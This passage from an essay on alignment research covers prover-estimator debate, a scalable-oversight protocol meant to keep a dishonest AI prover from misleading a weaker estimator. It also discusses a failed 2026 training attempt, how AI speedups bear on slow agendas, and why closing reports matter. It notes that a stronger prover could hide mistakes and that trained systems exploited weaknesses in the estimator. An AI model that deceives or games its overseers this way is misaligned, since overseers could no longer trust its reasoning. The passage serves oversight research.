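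The estimator no longer has to find the mistake. Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will most likely pick a true one, for which the estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If the prover does the same in the next round, the estimate will probably be off by about one point. The prover therefore gains little from an argument whose flaw neither side can locate.

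Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average winnings low without using much more computing power than the prover. Their proof that an honest prover can win assumes that the prover knows the correct answer to every subclaim and that the argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number that should be fairly small.

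Their example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two-thirds of them did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this claim, so ρ is 4. If each favourable study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. In a proof with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

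If an honest prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them along with the dishonest ones. Wrongly rejecting honest arguments is safer than accepting dishonest ones, but it limits what debate can be used for.

The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability by each subclaim's probability given the others, rather than its probability by itself. The proof was public, so Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun were able to find and correct the error, and the July 2026 version lists them as co-authors.

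*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) leaves open whether stable arguments exist when few independent pieces of evidence support the truth, and how people can tell in practice whether evidence is independent. Irving also said that the two debaters need similar abilities, because a stronger prover could hide mistakes from a weaker estimator.

Barnes was impressed by the technical work but replied that it does not solve the examples from 2020. Barnes had always seen the difficulty as telling fragile honest arguments apart from dishonest ones, and the new protocol rejects both. Irving largely agreed, and added that experiments since the original report had been too weak to detect the problem, so nobody knows how often it would arise in practice. It may be rare if most of what a model knows can be supported by a short, stable argument.

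The first full attempt to train systems with the new protocol failed. Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) trained a language model with about a billion parameters, very small by current standards, to debate questions about long passages of text. Training did not make its reasoning truthful. The systems exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative answers. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what a network learns by gradual adjustment, and argue that the model's small size does not fully explain the failure.

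This worry is reasonable because the theorems concern which strategies would win, not whether training finds them. But the experiment is weak evidence against the protocol, since the small model sometimes failed to state a valid probability even without training. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to match correct answers supplied by other AI systems, whereas in the theory it learns by trying to keep the prover's score down. A stronger model trained with the original rewards would be a better test.

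### Which verdicts of "too slow" could lapse?

A judgement that an agenda is too slow depends on how fast people can do the work, so it may stop being true as AI systems take over part of that work. That would be a good reason to return to the agenda, even if nothing new has been learned about its other claims.

Agendas have the most to gain if their problems are precisely stated and the slow part is finding a proof or improving a measurable result. People can check such work without trusting the system that did it. The question of when stable arguments exist is a good candidate because it is already partly mathematical. Agendas that still lack the right concepts would gain less.

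Suppose an agenda needs twenty years, three to work out the right questions and seventeen to answer them. If AI makes answering ten times faster, the agenda takes 4.7 years. With the same speedup, an agenda that needs seventeen years for the questions and three for the answers still takes 17.3 years. Progress in AI may also bring the deadline closer, and 4.7 years is too long for someone who now expects to have only three.

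MIRI's former Agent Foundations team had problems of both kinds. Some of its questions about when a system can trust its successor are close to mathematics, so it makes sense to re-estimate how long they would take with AI help. MIRI's leaders had also thought alignment was too hard for people at their present level of ability. AI systems that can prove new theorems would weaken that argument for the parts a computer can check. But a checked proof shows only that the theorem follows from its assumptions. Somebody still has to decide whether the theorem describes real AI systems, which was Dewey's main doubt about the research in 2017.

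Nobody outside MIRI can hand the problems of its 2017 programme to an AI system in the same way, because MIRI never published them in enough detail.

Resolution, a new organization where Irving now works, argues that it is time to automate alignment research. It plans to apply AI to alignment theory on a large scale, and its first topics include agent foundations. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grantmaker previously called Open Philanthropy has guaranteed $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. Resolution wants either to make progress towards alignment that warrants more confidence, or to find obstacles that show why alignment is hard. This resembles a no-lose experiment, provided that Resolution can state the obstacles as precisely as Barnes and Christiano stated theirs.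 So far it is a plan, and the grant is better evidence of renewed interest in theory than of AI's ability to do this kind of theory well.

### What good records cost

A closing report takes time from people who are often looking for their next job. If one member of a five-person group spends four weeks on it after three years of work, that is about half a per cent of the group's total effort. If the report could save another five-person group six months of repeated work, it is worth writing when the chance of this is above about 3%. The group that writes it gets little of the benefit, so a funder might reasonably hold back the last payment until the report arrives. Notes kept during the work make the report quicker to write and more accurate.

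Plans made in advance can also do harm if funders apply them too strictly. Fischer warns that requiring a no-lose theorem for every experiment would favour research that already has a strong theory, at the expense of exploration. Asking a young agenda to list the results that would refute it has the same effect. In its first year, a group may be able to name only a date for review and a few questions it hopes to clarify by then. It can add tests as its claims become more definite, as long as it writes each one down before seeing the result.

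Some findings are dangerous to publish, and MIRI feared that the results of its 2017 programme might be. A group with such findings can often still reveal which of its claims failed, how many approaches it tried, and whether they all failed at the same point, without describing the approaches. Sometimes even this reveals too much, for example if a competitor would learn that only one obstacle remains. The group can then leave a full report with an institution it trusts and set a date to reconsider releasing it, but it should do both before its members disperse.
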